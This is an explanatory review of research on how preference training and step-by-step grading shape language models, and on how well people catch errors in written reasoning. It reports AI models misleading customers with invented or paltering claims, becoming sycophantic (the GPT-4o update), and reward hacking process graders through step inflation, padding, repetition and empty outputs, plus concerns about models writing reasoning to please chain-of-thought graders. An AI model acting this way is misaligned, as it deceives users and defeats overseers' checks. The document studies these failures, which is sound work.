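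Zhu and colleagues find the same tendency on all five benchmarks in this comparison, but it has exceptions. Llama4-Maverick was right on 90% of MATH500, a set of competition problems, and had the highest balanced score there, 0.833. Qwen3 narrowly had the highest score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw confident wrong answers. Model size doesn't explain the tendency well, because the Qwen3 model they tested has 8 billion parameters, about as many as the three models they treat as small.

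DeepSeek-V3 was wrong on only 1.5% of MATH500 answers. That is three problems in a sample of 200, and half of its balanced score depends on them. Some of these few "errors" could be faults in the answer key. The raters were also cheaper, smaller models such as GPT-4.1-mini, and a stronger model's errors may be too hard for them to detect. The comparison gives users reason to expect that an accurate model's rare mistakes will be hard to catch, but it can't show that training to please people is the cause.

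### Nineteen students

To check whether language models were reasonable substitutes for people, Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and English. Each judged eight answers with justifications and eight without, drawn from 40 MATH500 items. The items came in equal numbers from the four groups, so half of the answers were wrong. The students had up to four minutes per item and no calculator or scratch paper.

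The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% of the time when they also saw the justification. The difference is about four verdicts in 150, too few to show that justifications did harm, but there is no sign that they helped. The students could often check an answer for themselves. When the language models had to reply at once, they were right only 55.0% of the time without a justification and 84.8% with one, so they relied on the justification much more than the students did.

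The students and the language models agreed at about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhu and colleagues call this high, though many researchers would call it moderate. To get that close, they let the models reason before judging an answer alone but made them judge a justification immediately. Letting them reason about the justification too would have raised their accuracy to 90.8%, with almost the same agreement. The balanced score therefore depends partly on how much the raters reason about a justification before judging it, and the main results use raters that judge it immediately.

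The students judged only competition mathematics and did not compare a model before and after preference optimisation. The claim that this stage of training hides errors rests on language models' judgements.

### Rewriting a justification so that errors show

Zhu and colleagues also rewrote justifications in different styles without changing the final answers, but this did not reliably help. They tried numbered steps with one calculation, claim or deduction each, then more formal prose, then a shorter version. On GSM8K, every style lowered the balanced score of all three models they tested. With numbered steps, the share of initially accepted wrong answers that raters later caught fell by 0.06 to 0.18 on GSM8K, but rose slightly on MATH500. Setting an argument out in steps was therefore not enough to make its errors easier to see, at least for a language model that gives one verdict on the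 whole argument.

Adding expressions of doubt to a model's least confident responses did not work either. The best result usually came from hedging every response or none, and the gain was typically below 0.02. The models' confidence often did not reflect whether they were wrong, so it was a poor guide to which responses needed a warning.

Two methods did raise the score. In the first, reflect-and-rephrase, a model compares a response with several others to the same question and describes where they disagree. It then rewrites the justification, marking the steps that now look doubtful. This can help with the ball problem, for example. GPT-4 solved it in 18.5% of attempts, so five more attempts would include at least one correct solution about 64% of the time. If one solution counts ten ways for the bags to match and another counts five, the disagreement points to the faulty line.

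This raised the balanced score for all three models on both sets of mathematics problems, by 0.024 to 0.083. It failed on the factual questions in TruthfulQA, where raters caught fewer of the wrong answers they had first accepted, whichever model had written them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that raters can find an inconsistency by following a calculation but have to check each factual claim against something else. Several responses may also repeat the same popular misconception, and their agreement would reassure the reader.

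A second method, oracle-rephrase, applies to factual questions. A model extracts the claims from a justification, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) judges each one, and the first model inserts notes beside those the stronger model judged false or could not verify. The balanced score rose by between 0.026 and 0.086 on the two sets of factual questions tested.

Both methods succeeded by adding information missing from the original justification. A rewriter that has only the faulty argument, and doesn't recognise the fault, can only reword it. The fact-checking method is also more like a second opinion than a better explanation. A rater can improve by trusting the notes without following the argument, but will then do badly if the checker is wrong.

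### Indifference to truth

A wrong justification can also mislead because the model no longer says what it has reason to believe. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, took their title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. They measure it with an index:

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here *p* is the model's internal probability that a statement is true, *y* is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it, and *r* is the correlation between the two. Suppose a model gives half of a set of statements a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. If it asserts the first half and denies the second, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it asserts half of each group, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1. A model that always claims the opposite of what it believes also gets 0, because its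 claims still depend on its beliefs. Liang and colleagues estimated those beliefs from the probabilities the model gave to the options in a multiple-choice question, which are only a rough guide to what a model "believes".

Their main experiment used a simulated shop. A customer, who could see only the prices of three products, asked an assistant about a feature. The assistant had information that the feature was present or absent, or had no information about it. This is how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature:

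| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285, and an older model, Llama-2-7B, showed a similar shift in its claims. Liang and colleagues found that the models had stopped reporting the truth more than they had lost track of it. In one example, a customer wanted a television with an OLED display. Before training, the assistant replied that two of the products did not specify their panel type. After training, it said those two could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours.

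Training had aimed at immediate customer satisfaction, and a customer who knows only the price cannot tell an honest recommendation from an invented one. Critics found a similar flaw in Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment, where the reward model never saw the story. The trained models came from *RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, which tested showing evaluators a simulation of what would happen next before they gave feedback. Models trained this way served users better than those trained on immediate feedback, and satisfaction stayed high. How well a trained model serves users therefore depends a great deal on what evaluators know when they approve an answer.

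The effects were much smaller outside the shop. Four kinds of misleading language became about 8 to 10% more frequent on a broader set of advice scenarios, and about 4 to 10% more frequent on political questions. Another language model did most of the judging. It agreed with the majority of human judges in 70 to 90% of cases, but those judges often disagreed with each other about what counted as bullshit.

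Paltering is a particular problem for step graders. It means making true statements that leave a false impression, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering became more common in the shop after training, and the customer's loss associated with it rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale. A grader who marks each sentence as true or false would find nothing wrong, because the fault lies in what the assistant leaves out.

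Other studies provide less evidence about the effect of ordinary preference training. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found an average deception rate of 43% among RLHF-trained models in simulated conversations. RLHF had not removed the behaviour, but it may not have caused it. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning makes models use more misleading strategies, including fabrication, when the reward is how far they shift someone's beliefs. Ordinary RLHF does not deliberately train for persuasion in this way. Earlier research had already found that people prefer long or assertive answers. *The Polite Liar* (2025) builds on the finding about assertiveness to argue that RLHF rewards models for sounding sure, but the argument is conceptual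 and includes no new measurements.

### When the graders are the users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a widely used model, and made it excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

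Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations of behaviour looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' positive signals and completed the rollout on 25 April. By 27 April it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and began withdrawing the update the next day.

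OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It said each change had looked beneficial on its own but published no breakdown of their effects on sycophancy, so it is unclear how much the thumbs-up data contributed. The incident also involved flattery and encouragement more than concealed mistakes in reasoning, and the problem became obvious within days. Still, it shows that approval from real users can look like evidence of improvement while a model gets worse.

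These users rated replies to their own messages, whereas paid annotators usually judge answers to someone else's question, and their employer can give them instructions, a reference solution or more time. These differences affect what a model learns. If a user has made a mistake, a reply that agrees with it may seem both pleasant and correct.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on such preferences makes a model agree with users' false beliefs more often. Under light optimisation, the change is approximately

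β × p(1 − p) × Δ

where β is the strength of the optimisation, *p* is how often the model already agrees with the mistake, and Δ is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting it. Training increases agreement if Δ is positive and reduces it if Δ is negative. The model's own certainty matters too. With the same reward gap, a model that agrees half the time shifts about thirteen times as much as one that agrees 2% of the time.

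To see how often the gap is positive, Shapira and colleagues added a mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses earned a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of questions. Using the same reward model to choose the highest-scoring of many responses made the model more sycophantic on those questions and more truthful on the others.

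Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback makes models more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, but they did not test this. Wen and colleagues' two reward models for question answering differed in this respect. One used feedback from Chatbot Arena visitors, who rate replies to their own questions, and the other used feedback from debate judges, who had not written the questions they judged. The false positive rate rose about equally with both, but the two sets of feedback differed in too many other ways for this to test the conjecture.

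## How has step grading been used, and what do models learn from step scores?

Wen and colleagues' evaluators gave one verdict on a whole output, so a fluent argument could win approval without anyone checking each line. Step grading is supposed to prevent this. Developers have used step scores to choose among solutions a model has already written and to train the model to write higher-scoring ones. The scores worked well for choosing solutions but have been much less reliable as a training reward, because models learned to get high scores without solving the problem. In nearly all of this work, the grader was a learned process reward model used in place of people.

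### Choosing among finished solutions

Most later research builds on the 2023 experiment by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4 to write out solutions to competition problems from the MATH collection, one step per line. People labelled the steps positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first negative one. Their public data set, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They then trained a process reward model, also built from GPT-4, to predict the labels.

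To test the reward model, the researchers had the solution-writing model attempt each of 500 new problems up to 1,860 times. The reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the product of these probabilities was the solution's score. For each problem, a program then checked the final answer of the highest-scoring solution against the answer key, and 78.2% of these answers were correct.

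When step scores are multiplied, one doubtful step gives the whole solution a low score. For example, nine steps scored 0.99 and one scored 0.2 give a product of 0.18. An extra step can never raise the product, so the rule slightly favours short solutions. Using the lowest step score instead of the product gave almost the same accuracy, 77.6%.

The main comparison was with an outcome reward model, trained only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question to choose from, the process reward model chose a correct one 72.9% of the time and the outcome reward model 63.8%. Choosing the most common final answer was correct 61.3% of the time. The process reward model also did better on MATH, by a margin that grew with the number of solutions.

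That growing margin is relevant to persuasive errors because a larger pool contains more right solutions but also more wrong ones that score well. Picking the top scorer is therefore a mild form of optimisation. On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, the outcome reward model did slightly worse as the pool grew, but the process reward model did not. The outcome reward model got worse because larger pools contained more wrong solutions that it overrated.

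However, the two reward models had learned from different data. The outcome model's training set was about ten times larger, while the process model's consisted mostly of wrong solutions chosen because they were hard to reject. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller reward models on identical solutions. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large process reward model graded these solutions instead of people. It leaned slightly towards approval, so the researchers counted a step as wrong whenever the model put the probability of a negative label above 20%. Training on step labels worked better than training on outcome labels at every amount of data, whether the outcome labels came from the answer key or from the large reward model.

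### Showing graders the most convincing wrong answers

For about 95% of the data, graders mostly saw solutions that a process reward model had ranked highly despite their wrong final answers. Lightman and colleagues call these "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. In each of ten rounds, the solution-writing model attempted every problem many times, and the current reward model ranked the attempts. A program removed those whose final answers matched the key, and graders received the highest-ranked solutions that remained. The researchers then retrained the reward model on all the labels collected so far.

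Only 13.2% of the solutions in these rounds ended in the right answer, but 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct. A convincing wrong solution consists mostly of correct steps, with the error somewhere among them.

The ball problem shows why such solutions make useful training data. Many wrong attempts will contain a blunder that the reward model already scores low, so a human label on one of them adds little. The attempt that arrives at 1/6 is also wrong but scores high, so the reward model must have misjudged at least one step. If a grader marks the line about five ways as negative, the label corrects that mistake. After retraining, solutions with the same error should rank lower, and the next round will find errors that the new version still overrates.

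Here, a convincing wrong answer goes to a person for correction, whereas training on approval rewards it highly and makes it more common.

In the experiments with smaller models, choosing mostly convincing wrong answers was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random. But in the same experiments, repeatedly retraining the model that chose the answers made it unstable and brought no improvement. The evidence is therefore stronger for showing graders convincing errors than for repeatedly retraining the model.

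The method depends on the answer key in two ways. The key separates convincing right solutions from convincing wrong ones, which the reward model cannot do because it rates both alike. The key also gives the grader a reason to recheck a solution that seemed sound.

Neither kind of help is available for hard open questions, so the procedure that removes persuasive errors when there is an answer key could reinforce them instead. A developer could still send graders the top-rated solutions, but if the reward model is reasonably accurate, most of them will be right. At the 78.2% accuracy on MATH, a grader would read three or four right solutions for every wrong one, without being told which were wrong. An error that got past both the reward model and the grader would enter the data with a positive label, which would train the reward model to score it higher.

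### What the graders were told

The researchers gave graders the final answer to help them correct their own misunderstandings, but withheld a worked solution to avoid biasing them towards one method.

Under the labelling instructions summarised in the paper's appendix, even a neutral step must be correct and contain only calculations that a reader can easily verify. A step that fails this test is negative, so a grader should reject a confident leap that nobody can easily check, even if it happens to be right. The main text is looser, and allows a neutral label for a step that is "subtly misleading" or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. When scoring solutions, Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as correct. This choice hardly affected accuracy on MATH (78.2% against 77.4%), but when an argument has no checkable answer, a grader needs to reject subtly misleading steps.

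Before the main rounds, each candidate labelled 30 solutions in which the researchers had marked the steps that a grader could reasonably call wrong. The researchers hired only candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. They hid 10 to 20 more of these test solutions in each round, removed graders whose performance fell too far, and wrote teaching material about common mistakes. They also discarded about a quarter of the collected solutions, including the test solutions and those that graders could not finish.

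Graders who meet a 75% pass mark could still disagree about many steps, even if they know the final answer. Lightman and colleagues published the pass mark but not how often graders disagreed.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

About six months earlier, Uesato and colleagues had measured how much graders disagree and tried step scores in training. They used GSM8K word problems and a 70-billion-parameter model. For each version of the model, two raters checked the reasoning in 200 solutions that reached the right answer.

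| Training | Solution chosen by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a reasoning error | Both raters found an error – at least one did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% |
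| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% | 2.1–22.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% | 2.6–8.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% | 0.5–7.1% |

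The versions in the first two rows got about the same number of problems wrong, but the one trained on final answers reasoned badly much more often when its final answer was right. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day and the question is how many he uses every two days. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got 12. A step grader should reject this solution even though its final answer matches the answer key.

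In these experiments, reinforcement learning meant generating many attempts, keeping the best and training the model to imitate them. When the reward depended on the final answer, the researchers kept the attempts that got it right. With an outcome reward model, they kept the attempt it scored highest. With a process reward model, they generated 96 candidates for each next step, kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there.

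Using an outcome reward model worked almost as well as using step labels. The model was trained only on whether solutions reached the correct answer, yet its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this result may not hold outside mathematics, because in mathematics bad reasoning rarely produces a right answer. In other settings, a model could, for example, raise its satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

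Training against step scores did no visible harm here, but it improved results only slightly over using the scores just to rank solutions. The reasoning error rate was 3.5% when the process reward model only ranked solutions and 3.8% after training against it, while the rate of wrong final answers fell from 14.1% to 12.9%. The training was brief, at most five rounds.

The last column shows why these figures can distinguish 20% from 4%, but not 3.4% from 3.8%. In the version with the fewest reasoning errors, the two raters never both found a mistake in the same solution, but at least one reported a mistake in 6.8% of solutions. These were school-level problems, and the graders in the same paper's labelling work had a reference solution.

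Lightman and colleagues later explained why process supervision beat outcome supervision on final answers in their study but not in this one. They said that a small amount of step labelling does about as well as a large amount of outcome labelling, and that more step labelling does better. Their experiments with smaller models followed that pattern.

### From ranking to reward

Lightman and colleagues did not train the solution-writing model on step scores, but they still called process supervision "inherently safer" because it rewards reasoning that people endorse and does not treat a good result as proof of good behaviour. Uesato and colleagues had made the related argument that training gives a model no incentive to tamper with a grader's later judgments if the reward for each action depends only on what the grader thinks of that action.

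Both arguments assume that the step grades are trustworthy. A learned reward model gives estimates, and reinforcement learning keeps pushing the model being trained towards whatever the reward model overrates.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, tested a process reward model trained on PRM800K, so its judgments derived from those of human graders. When the model chose among 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. The researchers then used its step scores as the reward for training several small Qwen models.

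Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its own reward and all the rewards that come after it. For a solution with *n* steps and no discount for later rewards, step *t* receives

G(t) = r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(n)

Cheng and colleagues show this effect in a nine-step response from training. The first three steps discussed how to approach the problem, and the other six tried to solve it. Four of those six were wrong, and the reward model correctly gave them negative scores.

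| Step | Content | Step score | Credit if scores are added | Credit if the worst step dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | Thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | Thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | Solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | Solving, wrong | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | Solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | Solving, wrong | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
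| 8 | Solving, wrong | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | Solving, wrong | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Training makes a step more likely if its credit is positive and less likely if it is negative. Adding the scores therefore encouraged the three thinking steps and discouraged everything after them, including the sound attempts at steps 4 and 6. The three thinking steps alone would have earned 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole response, and the model learned to write these opening steps and stop. Training collapsed after 25 updates. After 80 updates, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

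This happened because the reward added up judgments about whether each step was acceptable, and none of those judgments showed that the solution was making progress. The reward model did not have to accept any false statements. A careful person would also have passed the thinking steps, because nothing in them was wrong. Lightman and colleagues saw a milder version in their first phase of labelling, when people graded alternative next steps and a solution was built from those they accepted. Some solutions got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made very slow progress.

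Cheng and colleagues proposed giving credit according to the worst step. If *w* is the position of the lowest-scoring step, then

G(t) = min( r(t), …, r(n) ) for t ≤ w, and G(t) = 0 for t > w

The last column of the table comes from a softened version of this rule, in which every step in a failed response loses credit and the first wrong step loses the most. With this version, training on step scores alone brought the average to about 49%, roughly the same as training on final answers.

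The improvement lasted until around update 270, when accuracy fell sharply while the step reward kept rising. The same thing happened in every run that relied on step scores alone. The model had begun to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening line could score well even when it was the entire response. The benchmark averages don't show this decline because they come from the best saved version of each model.

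Adding final answers for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%, although nearly all of the extra gain came from one benchmark. In another model, also trained with those answers, the researchers doubled the weight on step scores. Long, repetitive responses that reached the right final answer began to earn full marks, and training collapsed within five updates.

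### How the scoring rule shapes the exploit

Models can also raise their reward by splitting their work into more steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a reward in which the share of steps marked correct made up 40% of the total. Models trained on it split simple operations into many small ones, which the paper calls "step inflation". Suppose a solution has three correct steps and one wrong one, so that 75% of its steps are correct. If the model splits each correct step into four, 12 of its 13 steps are correct, or 92%. The total reward rises by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the final answer is still wrong.

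Another version of the reward averaged the step scores, so a solution written as one correct step got a perfect score. Models learned to put the whole solution into a single step. The grader of such a solution gives one verdict on the whole text, which is what step grading was meant to replace.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a formula that avoids rewarding padding. Each step earns the logarithm of its estimated probability of being correct:

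r(t) = log q(t)

The sum of the logarithms of the step probabilities is the logarithm of the product that Lightman and colleagues used for ranking. A probability is never greater than 1, so its logarithm is never positive and an extra step can't increase the total. This formula therefore still favours short solutions, and the reward model can still overrate a bad step. The textbook also warns that a model rewarded for plausible steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

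Repetition is another common exploit. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), the rewards from two kinds of step scoring rose quickly while accuracy fell and outputs became long and repetitive. Tying the step rewards more closely to the final outcome prevented this. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model trained to criticise other models' answers, which raised its process reward by repeating the same criticism.

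These experiments show weaknesses in learned graders and scoring rules, but they are only indirect evidence about people. A person would notice a birthday greeting or a paragraph repeated twenty times. Padding with sound steps is more worrying, because a person who marks each step honestly would approve those steps too and have more text to read before reaching the error. The researchers measured accuracy and looked at how training failed, but they did not ask people to judge the wrong solutions. It is therefore unknown whether training on step scores also produces errors that human step graders are more likely to miss.

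### Current practice

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a reasoning model, DeepSeek lists process reward models, which grade reasoning step by step, among its unsuccessful attempts. It gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling is difficult to scale up. Finally, DeepSeek argues that reward hacking is inevitable once training relies on a learned step grader, and that retraining the grader takes more computing and complicates the process. DeepSeek still considers such models good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search. It gives no measurements in this passage and cautions that its failure does not mean the approach cannot work.

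For mathematics, coding and logic, DeepSeek used rules instead. A program compared the final answer with the key or ran the code against tests, and a smaller check covered the format. With these rewards, an early version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on a set of hard competition problems. The final R1 model's reasoning did receive some grading. One reward favoured keeping the reasoning in a single language, which made it easier to read but slightly reduced accuracy. A learned safety grader also evaluated the reasoning along with the answer.

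Step scores have also become less useful for ranking solutions as reasoning models have improved. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found that separate process reward models gave little or no benefit when choosing among solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes did worse than a majority vote.

Developers who still train process reward models often replace human labels with automatic ones. *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes human labelling as too expensive at scale and instead labels steps by tree search, in which a model explores different continuations of a solution. When a label depends on whether those continuations reach the right answer, it doesn't depend on whether a grader finds the step convincing, but someone has to supply the answer. Such a label measures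 whether the model can still reach that answer from the step, so a wrong step may get a good label if the model tends to correct it later.

Rewarding a model for a correct final answer protects against persuasion only when the answer can be checked, and it leaves the reasoning unexamined. A solution that counts two days in a day would still earn full marks if its final answer were correct. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, credits these rewards with much of the recent progress in reasoning but finds them limited in capturing the intermediate steps.

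OpenAI's position has changed since it published PRM800K. In a September 2026 document on safety cases for frontier AI training, it says it keeps the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, from automated graders during reinforcement learning. It does this because developers want to read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write what the grader scores highly. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring the reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

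OpenAI has not always kept this separation. Automated graders accidentally had access to the chain of thought during some of the training of its recent models, according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not made the reasoning harder to monitor, and mostly agreed with the company's analysis.

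## How well do people find errors in written reasoning?

A process reward model trained on human labels tends to miss the errors that people miss, so step grading depends on how many errors people catch. The 19 students in Zhu and colleagues' study did no better with a written justification than without one, but they judged only whether the answer was right. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 asked people to look for errors in the reasoning itself. In three of them, researchers planted errors in short arguments and counted how many readers noticed. In the fourth, people used a visual tool to search for a model's own errors in much longer reasoning.

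### Errors planted in moral arguments

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked 800 crowd workers to check one piece of reasoning each. Each worker saw an image, a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's verdict. The researchers chose moral questions because readers bring their own opinions to them and can't look up the right answer.

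GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, wrote the reasoning. A second model and two annotators checked that it was complete, consistent and faithful to the image. The researchers left some of these arguments unchanged and planted one error in each of the others. They created omissions by deleting a sentence that the verdict depended on and editing the surrounding text to hide the gap. They created contradictions by rewriting such a sentence so that it contradicted its original claim. They created invented details by adding something plausible that appeared in neither the image nor the description. Annotators reviewed 120 of the altered arguments and confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of them.

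Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Reported no error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 84.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Premise omitted | 39.4% | 60.6% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 31.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
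| Invented detail | 66.3% | 33.7% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants therefore missed 61% of omissions and about a third of the other two kinds of error, and 15.5% reported an error where there was none. These figures probably overstate how well people found the errors. Participants did not have to say what the error was, so someone who objected to a sound sentence still counted as having found the planted mistake. If 15.5% of people would report an error in any text, then only about 28% noticed the omission, compared with 63% for the contradiction and 60% for the invented detail.

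The participants were crowd workers who gave a single yes-or-no answer, and Park and colleagues did not measure their expertise. The researchers describe the question as testing whether ordinary readers notice a problem, not how well someone could review the argument sentence by sentence. A trained step grader should do better, but the order of difficulty may well be the same.

### Why a missing step is hard to mark

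For example, a picture might show a man cutting the lock off a bicycle. The argument that his behaviour is unacceptable is that he has no key, the bicycle belongs to someone else, and he rides away on it. If someone deletes the claim about ownership, the remaining statements about the picture are still true, and the verdict may still be right. But the argument now applies equally well to a man who has lost the key to his own bicycle.

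Someone grading this argument step by step has no step to mark for the missing claim. A grader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by checking a sentence against the picture. To notice an omission, the grader has to work out what the argument needs and then see that it isn't there.

The gap can still cause a visible error in a later step. The solution to the ball problem never mentions that Bob ends up with two balls of the same colour, and this omission leads to a wrong count, which a grader can mark as negative. The bicycle argument contains no wrong number. A grader could mark its conclusion as negative, but only if they check whether it follows from the earlier steps as well as whether it seems true. A grader who already thinks the man is a thief may not check whether it follows.

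Ordinary arguments also leave out many of their premises because writers expect readers to supply them, so a grader who rejected every argument with an unstated premise would raise many false alarms. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the deleted step too obvious to mention. If so, those participants accepted the gap rather than overlooked it, and the 39.4% figure may make them look more careless than they were.

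Language models have the same difficulty, as the researchers found when they gave a model three different sets of instructions for checking the reasoning:

| Instructions to the model | False alarms on clean reasoning | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a factual or logical error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Same task, with the three kinds of error defined | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
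| Check in particular for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

The model caught even fewer omissions than the participants did when asked the same general question. Giving it definitions helped a lot and did not increase false alarms. Warning it specifically about missing premises helped it catch a few more omissions, but it then objected to half of the clean arguments. The researchers did not test the definitions on people.

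It is less certain how often models leave out a necessary step on their own. Park and colleagues collected reasoning from six models, had GPT-5.2 label the errors, and reported omissions in roughly 56 to 68% of it. But they also reported that only 23% of GPT-5.2's own arguments contained any error, so the higher figures may be shares of the flawed arguments only. The 23% is also barely higher than the rate at which a model using the same definitions flagged errors in clean arguments, which was 20%. Omissions may be the most common error in natural reasoning, as Park and colleagues claim, but these figures don't establish how common they are.

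### Agreement and tone

For each situation, the researchers prepared one verdict that matched the benchmark's label, which reflects what its annotators thought, and one that opposed it. Participants mostly shared the annotators' views. After clean reasoning, their average agreement was 5.86 with a matching verdict and 2.54 with an opposing one. The verdict also changed how many errors they reported:

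| Reasoning | Reported an error, matching verdict | Reported an error, opposing verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Premise omitted | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

An unwelcome verdict raised reports of errors by 17 to 27 percentage points, and clean reasoning was no exception. The gap between flawed and clean reasoning changed much less. For contradictions it was 51 points with a matching verdict and 55 with an opposing one, and for omissions it shrank from 27 points to 21. Disagreement seems to have made people stricter without making them much better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. (Some complaints about "clean" arguments may have been fair, since an argument for a verdict that most people reject may well have a weakness that the annotators missed.)

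When the verdict matched the label, participants missed 69% of the omissions and nearly half of the contradictions and invented details. Graders who already believe a false conclusion would presumably be just as lenient with the reasoning for it.

Participants who agreed more with the verdict reported fewer errors (a correlation of −0.29), as did those who trusted the system more (−0.45). These correlations don't show that agreement makes people careless, because participants answered the question about errors first, and finding an error could have lowered their later ratings. The researchers also caution against a causal interpretation. People who overlooked a planted error gave the system an average trust score of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for reasoning without a planted error, while those who reported the error gave it 1.99.

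Participants were most likely to both miss an error and give a high rating for agreement or trust when the error was an omission. Among participants who saw an omission, the rate was 27.5% according to the main text, but an appendix gives 35 to 42%, depending on the verdict. These figures are inconsistent, but in both places the rate for the other kinds of error is below 15%.

The researchers also rewrote each argument in a hedged, neutral or confident tone by changing words such as "might" to "likely" or "definitely", keeping the length about the same. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of hedged arguments, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, and the effect was strongest for omissions. Participants' agreement and trust hardly changed.

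Those percentages appear to include arguments with no errors, so part of the drop could come from fewer false alarms. But only about a quarter of the arguments had no errors, and readers reported few problems in those to begin with, so readers of confident arguments must also have missed more real errors. A model can write "definitely" instead of "likely" without any better evidence, so training on approval can easily change its tone.

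### Plain steps, plans and subproblems

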